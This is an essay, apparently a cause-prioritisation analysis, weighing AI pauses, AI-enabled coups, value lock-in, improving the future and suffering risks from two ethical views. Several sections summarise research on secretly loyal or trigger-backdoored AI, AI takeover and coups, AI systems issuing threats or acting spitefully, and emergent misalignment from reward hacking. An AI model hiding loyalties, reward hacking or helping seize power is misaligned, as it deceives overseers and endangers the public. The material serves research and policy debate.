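Even a small chance that a short wait becomes permanent could outweigh its benefits. For example, the 75-day wait lowers a 20% risk by 0.43 percentage points. If it had more than about a 1-in-250 chance of becoming permanent, people alive today would do better to launch without it. A longtermist who thinks that nearly all of the future's value depends on superintelligence would have a similar limit of about 1 in 200. The same longtermist could accept up to about a 16% chance that a fifty-year ban would become permanent if the ban removed nearly all of a 20% risk, because the gain in safety would be much larger.

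The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. Bostrom is least worried about a leading company that uses its own lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But such leads are short, and Amodei, according to Parekh, says that American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another or more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A government moratorium could last longer, especially if it grew out of public hostility to AI. An international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent because development could not continue anywhere else. The draft treaty increases this risk by letting one country block the end of the ban. As a middle course, Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres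 were idle.

Bostrom also warns that the system needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. The draft treaty would give its agency detailed knowledge of the world's AI chips and suggests that inspectors might track the jobs and whereabouts of former AI researchers. The draft's safeguards include protections for whistleblowers and limits on the use of force, but a later government could ignore them.

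A longtermist should worry about this more than someone who cares only about people alive today. If a ban had a 1% chance of creating a permanent regime that destroyed nearly all of the future's value, that would be as bad for a longtermist as ten years of background existential risk. If the same regime halved the quality of life of people now alive for their remaining 40 years, a 1% chance of it would be as bad for each of them as losing about ten weeks of ordinary life. The loss would be far larger if medicine let them live under the regime for centuries.

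## A lasting seizure of power with the help of AI

A permanent dictatorship could arise without any ban on AI. A small group that controls advanced AI could use it to take over a country or the whole world and stay in power indefinitely. Such a regime might kill few people and let most others live comfortably. The harm to people alive today depends mainly on how the regime treats them, while a longtermist would judge the harm mainly by how long the regime lasts and what it does with the future.

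### Why a coup would need fewer people

Anyone trying to seize power today needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, so the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies, once it can do the work of the people who might refuse.

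The most open route starts when a head of government or a military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. Nobody has to be planning a coup at first, because armies have ordinary reasons to automate when their rivals do. The AI systems would not have to replace the whole army. Davidson and his co-authors note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

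The leaders of an AI company could instead train systems to be secretly loyal to them. Because AI increasingly helps build new AI, a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to its successors, until one of them controlled weapons. Armed forces would presumably test such systems first, but they might miss a well-hidden loyalty, especially if the company's technology was far ahead of theirs. Researchers have already built language models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears.

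A few people might also have sole access to AI that is much better than any human at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning. This would give them the equivalent of a huge staff of experts, with nobody who might resign or warn the public.

Even a small lead in AI could become decisive. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that if growth keeps accelerating, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger, even when everyone is on the same path. Suppose two countries' economies follow the same path, one a year behind the other, and the leader's economy doubles each time the time it has left before some limiting date halves. The leader's economy is 10% larger with ten years to go, twice as large with one year to go, and 13 times as large with one month to go. Physical limits would eventually end such growth, but perhaps not before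 the leader could overcome everyone else's defences. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other in AI development. She also warns that every country's military could eventually depend entirely on AI for protection against other countries' AI.

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates that if superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, there is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. That figure is low mainly because a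 government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The estimates combine gut judgments with a simple model, and nonplus gives wide ranges.

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is writing about rogue AI systems that overthrow governments by force, so his doubts apply less to a president who already commands the army. But a coup by people could also end with the AI in charge, because plotters who replace human helpers with AI have to trust it and have few people left to check what it is doing.

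Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, to audit them for secret loyalties, and to share the most powerful systems with several parties so that no small group has sole access to them. They want governments to oversee the leading AI projects more closely and to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Leaders have a reason to agree to such rules now because none of them can be sure of winning a later struggle for power.

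Current practice in the United States falls well short of this. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) reports that AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House in September 2026 that leaves audits to the companies' own boards. The commitment names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. A company's board is poorly placed to discover a loyalty that the company's own leaders ordered staff to build into its AI. Governments are not neutral either. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs regard a recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning shot.

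### How a regime could preserve its goals

Past dictatorships have ended through invasion, rebellion, social change or the death of the ruler. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove all of these causes. The result would be lock-in, meaning that a state of affairs becomes permanent or nearly so.

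The regime would first need an accurate record of its aims. Written laws leave gaps that later generations fill in their own way. A regime with AGI could store a whole artificial mind that understands its founders' aims, and consult a fresh copy whenever a new question arose. It could keep many copies of this mind's data and correct errors by majority vote. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of error, a majority of three is wrong about once in 3,000 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. If the copies were spread around the world, no local disaster could destroy them all.

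The regime would also need AI systems that faithfully pursue those aims. Making AI do what people intend is an unsolved problem, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an established regime would face an easier version of it. Human-level AI would be enough, and the regime could use slow, expensive methods because it could ban competing AI.

Those systems might still change their goals as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the regime could regularly reset them to an earlier, well-tested state. It could also have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. Before an important decision, it could brief several copies of the original mind in different ways. A very cautious regime could ban philosophical inquiry that might change its values, or halt technological progress.

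Finally, the regime would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. If AI ran the army and the economy, a strike or mutiny would achieve nothing. The regime could also assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching one person all year would have cost about $88,000, nearly seven times the world's average income per person. A hundredfold fall in the price of computing would bring that below $900. The regime might not need to watch everyone so closely, since it would mainly have to stop people from building powerful weapons or founding a rival power in space.

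Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that all this is feasible, not that it is likely. They are confident that goals could be stored and attacks resisted, but less sure that AI systems would stay loyal. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens, and that this possibility deserves a probability of at least 20%. Their argument also assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power, so the danger is real only if something like the coup in Davidson's report, extended from one country to the world, could happen first.

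### Forty years of tyranny or a million

Suppose that everyone alive today has 40 years left, and that humanity would otherwise survive for another million years at its present size. A regime then takes over and makes every year half as good as it would have been. Each person alive today loses the equivalent of 20 good years, half of what they would lose to immediate extinction. They lose the same amount whether the regime falls after 40 years or lasts the whole million.

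A longtermist who counts all years equally would consider the 40-year regime a tiny loss compared with extinction, because it eliminates 20 good years out of a million, while the million-year regime eliminates half a million. The table also includes people who could expect another 1,400 years of life, Bostrom's figure for a world with radical life extension.

| Outcome | Loss for present people with 40 years left | Loss for present people with 1,400 years left | Loss for a longtermist |
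|---|---|---|---|
| Regime lasting 40 years | 50% | 1.4% | 0.002% |
| Regime lasting a million years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Immediate extinction | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Relative to extinction, a brutal regime that lasts one generation is therefore far worse on the present-person view than on the longtermist view. A mild but permanent regime is worse, relative to extinction, on the longtermist view.

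In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Rose Hadshar described a mild regime in which voters choose whichever candidate offers the best material benefits and are content because they are getting rich. A handful of people decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else believes. Many people would hardly notice a change in their political rights. Almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. If the regime made life 5% worse, each person alive today would lose the equivalent of about two good years, one-twentieth of the loss from extinction.

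For a longtermist, the same regime could be almost as bad as extinction. Suppose the rulers treated everyone well but permanently confined humanity to Earth. People alive today would lose almost nothing. But by Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, about 10<sup>14</sup> people would live in the future instead of 10<sup>24</sup>, so the regime would destroy all but one ten-billionth of the future's value.

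The rulers' values matter as much as how long they last. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson says that AI values might be better on average than human ones but also more varied, so an AI bad enough to seize power could have worse values than a human who did the same. He qualifies this, because whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law and other people's freedom than on their long-term aims. *New 80k problem profile* reports the view that it hardly matters whether a human or an AI takes over, because most of the future's value is lost either way. A longtermist who agrees should worry about as much about human dictators as about AI takeover. Someone who cares only about people alive today should worry much more about whichever is more likely to kill those people.

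The risk of a lasting seizure of power makes obedient AI less valuable, especially to longtermists. Suppose a breakthrough in making AI obedient lowers the chance that AI kills everyone from 20% to 10%. On nonplus's estimate, a tiny group would control the future in about 2.3 of those 10 percentage points. If a longtermist thinks that outcome is 90% as bad as extinction, the breakthrough is worth about as much to them as removing 7.9 points of extinction risk. If the regime would make present lives 10% worse, the breakthrough is worth 9.8 points to people alive today. Both the longtermist and people alive today should still welcome the breakthrough, but the longtermist has much more reason to also fund work against coups.

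A donor who counts only people alive today might also fund that work. Counting years of life, the $1 billion AI safety grant in the earlier example beat malaria nets at any risk of immediate extinction above 0.46%. If the danger is instead a regime that makes everyone's remaining life 10% worse, the break-even risk is 4.6%, ten times higher. At a risk of 23%, the grant would beat the nets if the regime made life at least 2% worse. But nonplus's 23% applies only if superintelligence arrives and does what its controllers want, so the overall risk is lower. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars would reduce it.

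### Longer lives and earlier cures

Radical life extension brings the two views closer because people alive today would live under a lasting regime for centuries. If they have 1,400 years left, they lose 20 good years under a temporary regime and 700 under a permanent one, so they too have a strong reason to care whether the regime can end. The effect is much weaker for people who give later years less weight.

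The prospect of longer lives can also make dictatorship attractive. Suppose an autocrat could deliver a cure for ageing ten years sooner than a democracy, perhaps by overriding regulators and concentrating the country's computing power on medicine. About 9% of people now alive would die during those ten years. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and counts their years equally, should accept the autocrat if the regime would make those people's lives less than about 9% worse, even permanently. For a longtermist, the ten years matter because of background existential risk, which at 0.1% a year adds up to only about 1%, so a longtermist should refuse if the regime would destroy more than about 1% of the future's value.

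A benevolent autocracy might not stay benevolent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies have served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. Once AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, a ruler has little practical reason to keep the public healthy or prosperous. The paper argues that people could gradually lose their influence this way even without a coup. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a society with AGI could be so rich that a regime could provide everyone on Earth with great material comfort and still remain stable. The public's welfare would then depend on what the ruler wanted.

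A regime seeking stability could freeze technology before anyone had stopped ageing. People who could otherwise expect to live 1,400 years would then get only 40, a loss of 97%, which is nearly as bad for them as extinction.

### Which safeguards each view would pay for

Safeguards that cost little and hardly delay useful AI make sense on both views. These include training AI to refuse to help with coups, testing it for secret loyalties, and requiring several people to approve important military commands. Steckler makes a practical argument for some of this work. He expects officials to dismiss dramatic takeover scenarios, but thinks they would listen to concerns about poorly controlled AI in today's armed forces. He also thinks many of the same solutions would help against both.

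The two views diverge when a safeguard takes time. Suppose that testing every system thoroughly for secret loyalties would delay superintelligence by a year, and that a successful launch would end ordinary death. About 0.76% of humanity would die during the delay. For people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a permanent regime that halved their quality of life by more than about 1.5 percentage points. If the regime would make life only 10% worse, the delay would have to lower that chance by about 7.6 points. A longtermist who expected either regime to destroy nearly all of the future's value would require a reduction of only about 0.1 points.

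Only a longtermist would devote substantial resources to safeguards that matter mainly after everyone now alive is dead. One example is a rule that any institution run by AI must remain open to change through voting or moral reflection, with enough monitoring to enforce the rule for thousands of years. Another is an agreement that no single power may claim the resources of space. Without radical life extension, neither would do much for people alive today. Some longtermists would also work to improve the values of societies in which nobody seizes power.

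Sharing powerful AI widely is harder to judge because it makes a coup more difficult but also gives more people the means to build weapons. If sharing added a 1% chance of a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, it would cause 8.2 million expected deaths. For people alive today, preventing a mild regime might not be worth that risk. A longtermist who expected humanity to recover from the pandemic could accept the risk for even a small reduction in the chance of permanent tyranny.

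### Doubts about permanence

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could fix the future's values in this way. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that immortality does not keep an agent's values stable. Cities and companies can outlive any person, yet their values often change. Software can last forever too, but in practice people keep changing it and it stops working well. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman offer a partial answer, which is that a regime could reset its software and, if necessary, stop the world around it from changing. But the more completely it froze the world, the less able it might be to handle unforeseen problems.

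Hanson also doubts that one power could take over the world without a sudden leap in AI ability, and he considers such a leap unlikely. This is a stronger objection, because the argument for lock-in assumes that somebody already dominates the world. A dictator who controlled only one country would still face foreign rivals, like those who ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. A regime might come to dominate gradually, or several powers might agree to enforce a common settlement, but either would give opponents more time to resist.

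Hanson expects any power that ruled Earth to face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This point matters less, because a regime that lasted even a million years would still be a disaster by longtermist standards. He is more persuasive when he warns that a central authority strong enough to prevent lock-in could cause it. An agency that enforced a rule for thousands of years could do the same, however good its original purpose.

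Some people who take lock-in seriously also have doubts about it. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, called lock-in a weak point of his own case in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that almost nobody might choose to create an institution that they could not later change. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Removing the threat of rebellion would probably do more to make a regime last than stopping its ruler from ageing.

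These doubts matter much more to a longtermist than to someone concerned with people alive today. A regime has an even chance of lasting a million years only if its chance of collapsing in any given year is at most about one in 1.4 million. If that annual chance is 1% instead, the regime lasts a century on average. In the earlier example, the loss for people with 40 years left then falls only from 50% to 41% of the loss from extinction, while the loss for a longtermist falls from 50% to 0.005%. Even a 1% chance that the regime would last a million years would raise the longtermist's figure to about 0.5%, but almost all of that would come from an outcome the longtermist considers very unlikely.

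## A programme to improve the future if humanity survives

Even without a dictator, the future could fall far short of its potential. People might be free, rich and happy, but mistreat the digital minds that work for them, or never use the resources of other galaxies to create more good lives. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, argues that preventing this kind of failure is roughly as important as preventing extinction. People alive today also want a better future, but they would do very well in many futures that MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, count as an almost total loss.

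### Survival and quality

MacAskill splits the expected value of the future into two factors. One is the chance that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe, and the other is the average quality of the future if it does. He measures quality as a percentage of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. A future has a quality of 50% if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction.

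In his main illustration, which is close to his own view, the chance of survival is 80% and the quality is 10%. Multiplying them gives an expected value of 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Raising the quality to 100% instead would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. On these numbers, the loss from poor quality is 36 times the loss from catastrophe, and raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

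If *s* is the chance of survival and *q* is the quality, the ratio of the two losses is

*s* × (1 − *q*) ÷ [*q* × (1 − *s*)]

The table applies this to other estimates. A number above 1 means that poor quality is the larger problem.

| Chance of survival | Quality 10% | Quality 50% | Quality 80% | Quality 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 36 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 171 | 19 | 4.8 | 1 |
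| 99% | 891 | 99 | 25 | 5.2 |

In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill (2025) concedes that the argument fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe is very likely. A commenter, Seth Herd, replied that most people who have studied AI alignment closely put the risk far above 10%. A higher risk makes the ratio smaller, but if quality is 10%, poor quality is still nine times as large a problem at a 50% risk, and survival becomes the larger problem only when its chance falls below 10%. The low estimate of quality therefore matters more to the argument than the estimate of risk.

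The same formula works on the present-person view if quality means how good life would be for people now alive. Suppose they have an 80% chance of survival, and a successful launch of superintelligence would give them lives 95% as good as the best they could have. Their expected loss from catastrophe would then be about five times their expected loss from the shortfall in quality.

Working on a larger problem is not always a better use of money. MacAskill thinks the best argument against his position is that the future is hard to improve. Suppose $1 billion of safety work would lower a risk from 20% to 19.8%. To do as much good for the long-term future, a rival programme would have to raise the future's quality from 10% to 10.025%. That change is small, but nobody knows how to measure it or check that it went in the right direction.

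### Why a near-best future is hard to reach

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other great wrongs. These wrongs often seemed normal at the time, even to the victims. Today, farms keep tens of billions of animals in misery. Future societies could make equally serious mistakes without noticing.

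They then imagine a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live very happy lives, free from war and unnecessary suffering. It could still go badly wrong by some moral standards. Its digital workers might be much worse off than they could have been. Its people might have pleasure without knowledge or friendship, or knowledge and friendship without pleasure, and philosophers disagree about which loss would be greater. If value grows in proportion to the resources that a civilisation uses well, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

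If the value of the future is a product of several factors, a single failure can destroy most of that value. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value of the future is about 3% of the maximum.

One objection is that common-sense utopia sounds nearly perfect, so a theory that scores it near zero must be wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this objection seriously. A theory on which value grows in proportion to resources would rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. One way to avoid that result is to limit how much good humanity's future can contain. But if the theory adds up good and bad separately, with similar limits on each, tiny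 flaws become disastrous. Suppose one star system's worth of good gets halfway to the upper limit. Then one star system's worth of bad gets halfway to the lower limit, and a civilisation across 10<sup>22</sup> stars could lose half its value because of a single bad star system.

A theory that caps the total of good minus bad is less demanding, but it also has a strange implication. In a vast civilisation where good and bad exactly cancel out, adding one pleasant solar system could turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most plausible theories are demanding. Their argument is careful, but it relies on choosing among theories that all have odd implications. Someone more confident that a common-sense utopia would be excellent than that any of these theories is true can reasonably put quality much higher than 10%.

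On the present-person view, a much wider range of futures counts as good. Nobody alive today loses anything if galaxies go unused or future people are never born, and common-sense utopia would give living people most of what they want. The main reason for doubt is that the best possible experiences might be far better than any that people have had. If superintelligence could provide them, living people might also gain a great deal from a future better than common-sense utopia.

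### Reflection, trade and threats

People might find the narrow target by looking for it with the help of superintelligent advisers, which could correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning and work through moral arguments for the equivalent of millions of years. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would bring everyone to the same view. Over that much reflection, small differences in how people revise their views could lead them to very different conclusions. If there are objective moral truths, people might learn them and not care. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones.

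Wealth would not necessarily make people more generous either. By a rough estimate in the essays, billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year, though one might expect people who have everything they want to spend the rest on moral causes.

Trade between people with different values looks more promising. A majority might want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a small minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. If the majority kept the Milky Way and the minority got the other galaxies, both groups would have nearly everything they wanted. Trade works less well between groups that want the same resources for different purposes, and it fails if a few people hold all the power and none of them has the right values.

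Threats could undo these gains. A group could promise to create suffering unless others gave in to its demands. If 1% of all resources went into carrying out such threats, the future would lose about two percentage points of its value, assuming suffering counts as much as happiness of equal size. If suffering counted a hundred times as much, the future would be worse than extinction.

MacAskill once put the quality of the future below 1%. These arguments led him to raise his estimate to nearly 10%, and after further analysis he put it between 5% and 10%. The estimate is his judgement rather than the output of a model.

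A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question session with Moorhouse in 2026, asked why anyone should aim at a target they will probably miss. They compared society to a ship at sea and suggested improving the ship so that it reliably moves to better waters, instead of steering for one small island. MacAskill's proposal is similar. He wants to reach "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and society can still guide itself towards the best outcomes, rather than commit to any particular ideal.

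### Whether early choices last

One objection is that even if the future would otherwise go poorly, present efforts to improve it might fade within a few centuries, while extinction is permanent. In response, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that technologies that could keep a regime in power indefinitely could also preserve better choices. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that people may learn to edit their own beliefs, so a zealot could choose never to doubt again. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) writes that a government that entrenches itself for a short time might use that time to entrench itself for longer. He expects about a third of the uncertainty about the future's value to be settled this century, mostly by events other than extinction or AI takeover.

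MacAskill also points out that the objection would undermine the longtermist case for preventing an AI takeover. An AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build its own civilisation, and anyone who thinks that nobody can predict which civilisations will be better has no long-term reason to prefer a human one. For someone who cares about people alive today, the eight billion deaths are reason enough to prevent such a takeover.

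His reply shows that some early choices could last, but a programme also needs a way to tell which choices are better. Forethought's proposals so far offer little help with that. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) accepts that the case "stands or falls" with the concrete actions it lists, and describes them as potential actions that have had little vetting.

### What people alive today would pay for

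Moorhouse does not think the programme needs longtermism. He said in the discussion thread that longtermism is "rarely a crux" in choosing among Forethought's topics, because those topics could matter enormously within our own lifetimes. He is right that living people have a large stake in how society uses advanced AI. They want a share of the prosperity, as well as courts and governments that still work.

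But people who survive can correct many mistakes. Suppose a bad policy makes life 10% worse for twenty years before voters repeal it. Someone with 40 years left loses 5% of the value of their remaining life, while someone with 1,400 years left loses only 0.14%. As with a lasting regime, both would lose the full 10% if the policy were permanent. Living people, though, will notice the mistakes that hurt them and try to correct them. However, many of the mistakes that worry MacAskill would hurt only beings who cannot complain, such as people who never exist or digital minds whose designers made them content to serve.

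Malaria nets are again a useful benchmark for donors. A billion dollars' worth would save about 200,000 children and 14 million years of life, or about 15 hours for each person now alive. A donor who counts only present people should therefore prefer a billion-dollar programme to improve the future if it gives the average living person the equivalent of more than 15 extra hours of good life. The American government could accept a much smaller benefit. If it values a person's remaining 40 years at $10 million, the programme needs to give the average American the equivalent of only about six extra minutes.

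The character of AI systems, meaning the values and habits that developers train into them, is the priority most likely to pass the donor's test. MacAskill wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values and to accept correction. Living people would benefit from honest advice and from AI that refuses to help with a coup, and 15 hours is a small requirement for a technology that people may consult every day. But companies already have commercial reasons to make AI pleasant and useful, so donors should pay for qualities that customers overlook, which may include good moral reasoning. Moorhouse notes that moral reasoning is hard to train because people disagree about what good reasoning looks like, and he thinks AI might learn to tell people what they want to hear. A longtermist would pay much more to fix this, because AI advisers could influence which values last.

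The two views differ almost completely on digital minds. MacAskill expects digital beings to outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one, even if they never leave the solar system, partly because the sun gives out two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Giving them too few rights could leave them badly off, but giving them full voting rights could quickly put them in control of society. Ben West, another commenter on the forum post, cited this danger to argue that it is hard to find interventions that reliably improve the future. On the present-person view, unless some AI systems already have welfare of their own, rules for digital minds are worth funding only to the extent that they protect living humans. A donor who holds that view would oppose a welfare rule that made AI services much more expensive.

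Rules for space resources are worth even less to people alive today. The first settlers could end up controlling nearly everything within reach, and MacAskill thinks settlement could begin within decades. But dividing the reachable galaxies equally among everyone now alive would give each person more than two, and hardly anyone would benefit much from a second. Living people might value rules on data centres in orbit or on satellites that affect their security, but they would care very little about who owns distant stars. Even Moorhouse, who works on space governance, does not expect binding treaties to hold or think space governance should be effective altruism's next big cause.

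Some ways of keeping moral questions open require very little sacrifice. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, suggests that major treaties on digital rights and space should lapse unless governments renew them, and that governments should temporarily ban claims on resources in space. A renewal clause also lets people alive today correct mistakes, so it makes sense on both views.

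A pause for moral reflection must bring a much larger benefit to be worthwhile for people alive today than for the long-term future. If a successful AI launch would end ordinary death, about 0.76% of today's population would die because of a one-year pause, so life for the rest would have to become about 0.77% better to make up for it. A longtermist who puts background existential risk at 0.1% a year would need the quality of the future to rise only from 10% to 10.01%. One reply in the discussion thread favoured pausing in two years over pausing now, because AI could by then help with the thinking, perhaps making the pause ten times as useful.

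### Why a longtermist might put extinction second

MacAskill treats the quality of the future and humanity's survival as roughly comparable priorities, without ranking quality higher. He says that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival. Several of his arguments could still lead a longtermist to spend less on preventing extinction than someone who cares only about the present generation would.

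One argument for this programme is that people should be willing to fund their own survival out of self-interest. Most would pay a great deal to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them, but few would pay to prevent a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now. MacAskill argues that existential risk can be high only if many people fail badly at protecting themselves. Rohin Shah, commenting on MacAskill's post, said such a failure would not be surprising, since people spend more on their local sports teams than on research into ageing, which kills nearly everyone who escapes other causes. MacAskill answered that people care far more about dying in the next ten years. Another commenter, David Mathers, noted that the group can fail even if individuals are rational, because a careful company may expect a careless one to go ahead anyway. Current safety budgets support Shah and Mathers. If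 governments started to pay what their citizens' safety is worth, longtermist donors would have good reason to move their money to improving the quality of the future.

Human extinction might also matter less for the long-term future than for people alive today, because another civilisation could replace ours. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If those civilisations would be as good as ours, the long-term value of preventing human extinction could be about 75% lower than it first appears, though its value to people alive today would be unchanged.

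MacAskill adds that a world that only just avoids catastrophe is probably badly run, so its future may be worse than average. A commenter called Larks disagreed, arguing that competition between companies and countries increases the danger from AI but has also driven much of human progress. MacAskill accepted the point about the past but doubted it would hold after advanced AI, when science and economic growth may no longer depend on competition. This is the least certain of his arguments, and he has said he feels torn about how centralised a good future should be.

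*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case where these priorities conflict. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but it would permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing control over citizens. A longtermist should reject it, because the loss is about five times the gain. People alive today should accept it if it would make their own lives less than 1% worse.

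## Research to prevent extreme suffering caused by AI

Most of the disappointing futures that worry MacAskill would still be better than extinction. A suffering risk is the risk of a far worse future, with suffering on a scale beyond anything that has existed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes the small organisation's attempts to prevent this, mainly by studying how powerful AI systems could come into conflict and how they could cooperate instead. For someone who cares only about people alive today, this work is usually less important than preventing extinction. On a person-affecting view that counts future misery as bad but not the absence of future happiness, it can be thousands of times more important. Longtermists disagree about how the two compare.

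### How conflict between AI systems could cause suffering

AI could cause vast suffering without anyone intending it. An AI with no concern for suffering might create digital workers that can suffer, or simulate evolution in such detail that the simulated animals suffer. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer. According to Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, the Center worries most about suffering that AI systems create deliberately during a conflict.

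AI could cause extreme suffering by carrying out threats. Suppose a compassionate AI and an indifferent AI want the same resources. The indifferent AI can threaten to create millions of suffering minds unless it gets them, although it gains nothing from the suffering. The compassionate AI may refuse because giving in would invite more threats. The indifferent AI may then carry out the threat so that others will believe the next one.

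Bargaining can also fail when neither side starts with a threat. Suppose two AI systems could divide 100 planets peacefully. One thinks an equal split is fair, and the other thinks it deserves 70 because it contributed more. If both have committed to punishing unfair offers, they will fight, even though each would have preferred almost any peaceful division. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni expects highly rational AI systems to fight for many of the same reasons that rational humans do. For example, each side may misjudge how strong the other is or what it would accept.

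An AI might also be spiteful, meaning it wants others to do badly. Training could produce this trait if harming rivals helps an AI win, much as evolution may have favoured vengefulness in humans. A model could also copy vengeful behaviour from human writing.

Finally, an attempt to make an AI care about suffering could go slightly wrong. Most mistaken goals have nothing to do with suffering, but an AI meant to reduce suffering would try to create as much of it as possible if an error reversed its goal. DiGiovanni describes a harmless case at OpenAI, where a bug made a language model maximise the kind of output that people had rated badly. He calls this sort of error a "near miss".

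### Proposed remedies and recent experiments

One proposed defense against threats to cause suffering is to give an AI a surrogate goal. Developers would train the AI to care as much about preventing a harmless event, such as the destruction of a worthless digital token, as about preventing real suffering. Anyone who wanted to threaten the AI could then threaten to destroy the token instead. If bargaining failed, only the token would be lost.

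Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how AI systems negotiate that leaves every party at least as well off as before. Both sides keep their bargaining positions, but a failed negotiation does less damage. However, the threatening side has to accept the token as a substitute. It might refuse if it suspected that the AI did not really care about the token, or would resist more stubbornly when only a token was at stake.

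In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk began drafting policies that AI companies could adopt to make safe Pareto improvements more likely. It also studied when AI systems would fail to use such improvements by default and when efforts to promote them might backfire. For 2026 it planned to turn the drafts into specific requests to companies.

The Center's experiments in 2025 concerned the personas, or characters, that language models take on. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave maliciously in unrelated situations. The Center's researchers contributed to the original paper on this. They also found the effect in models trained on examples of reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. In another case study, the training data contained no misaligned behaviour.

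They then led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The model learns to associate the behaviour with that instruction and is less likely to adopt it as a general trait. Anthropic found that the technique prevented the broader misalignment that can follow from reward hacking.

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce malicious characters and that a simple change can reduce the problem. They are much weaker evidence about how superintelligent systems would negotiate. A more direct experiment, which tests whether training on zero-sum games makes a model spiteful, was still unpublished at the end of 2025.

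### Why some people put suffering risks first

In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures. A few tickets lead to utopia, many to futures that mix happiness with serious suffering, and some to suffering on an unprecedented scale. They argue that people who care especially about suffering should try to remove the worst tickets instead of buying as many as possible.

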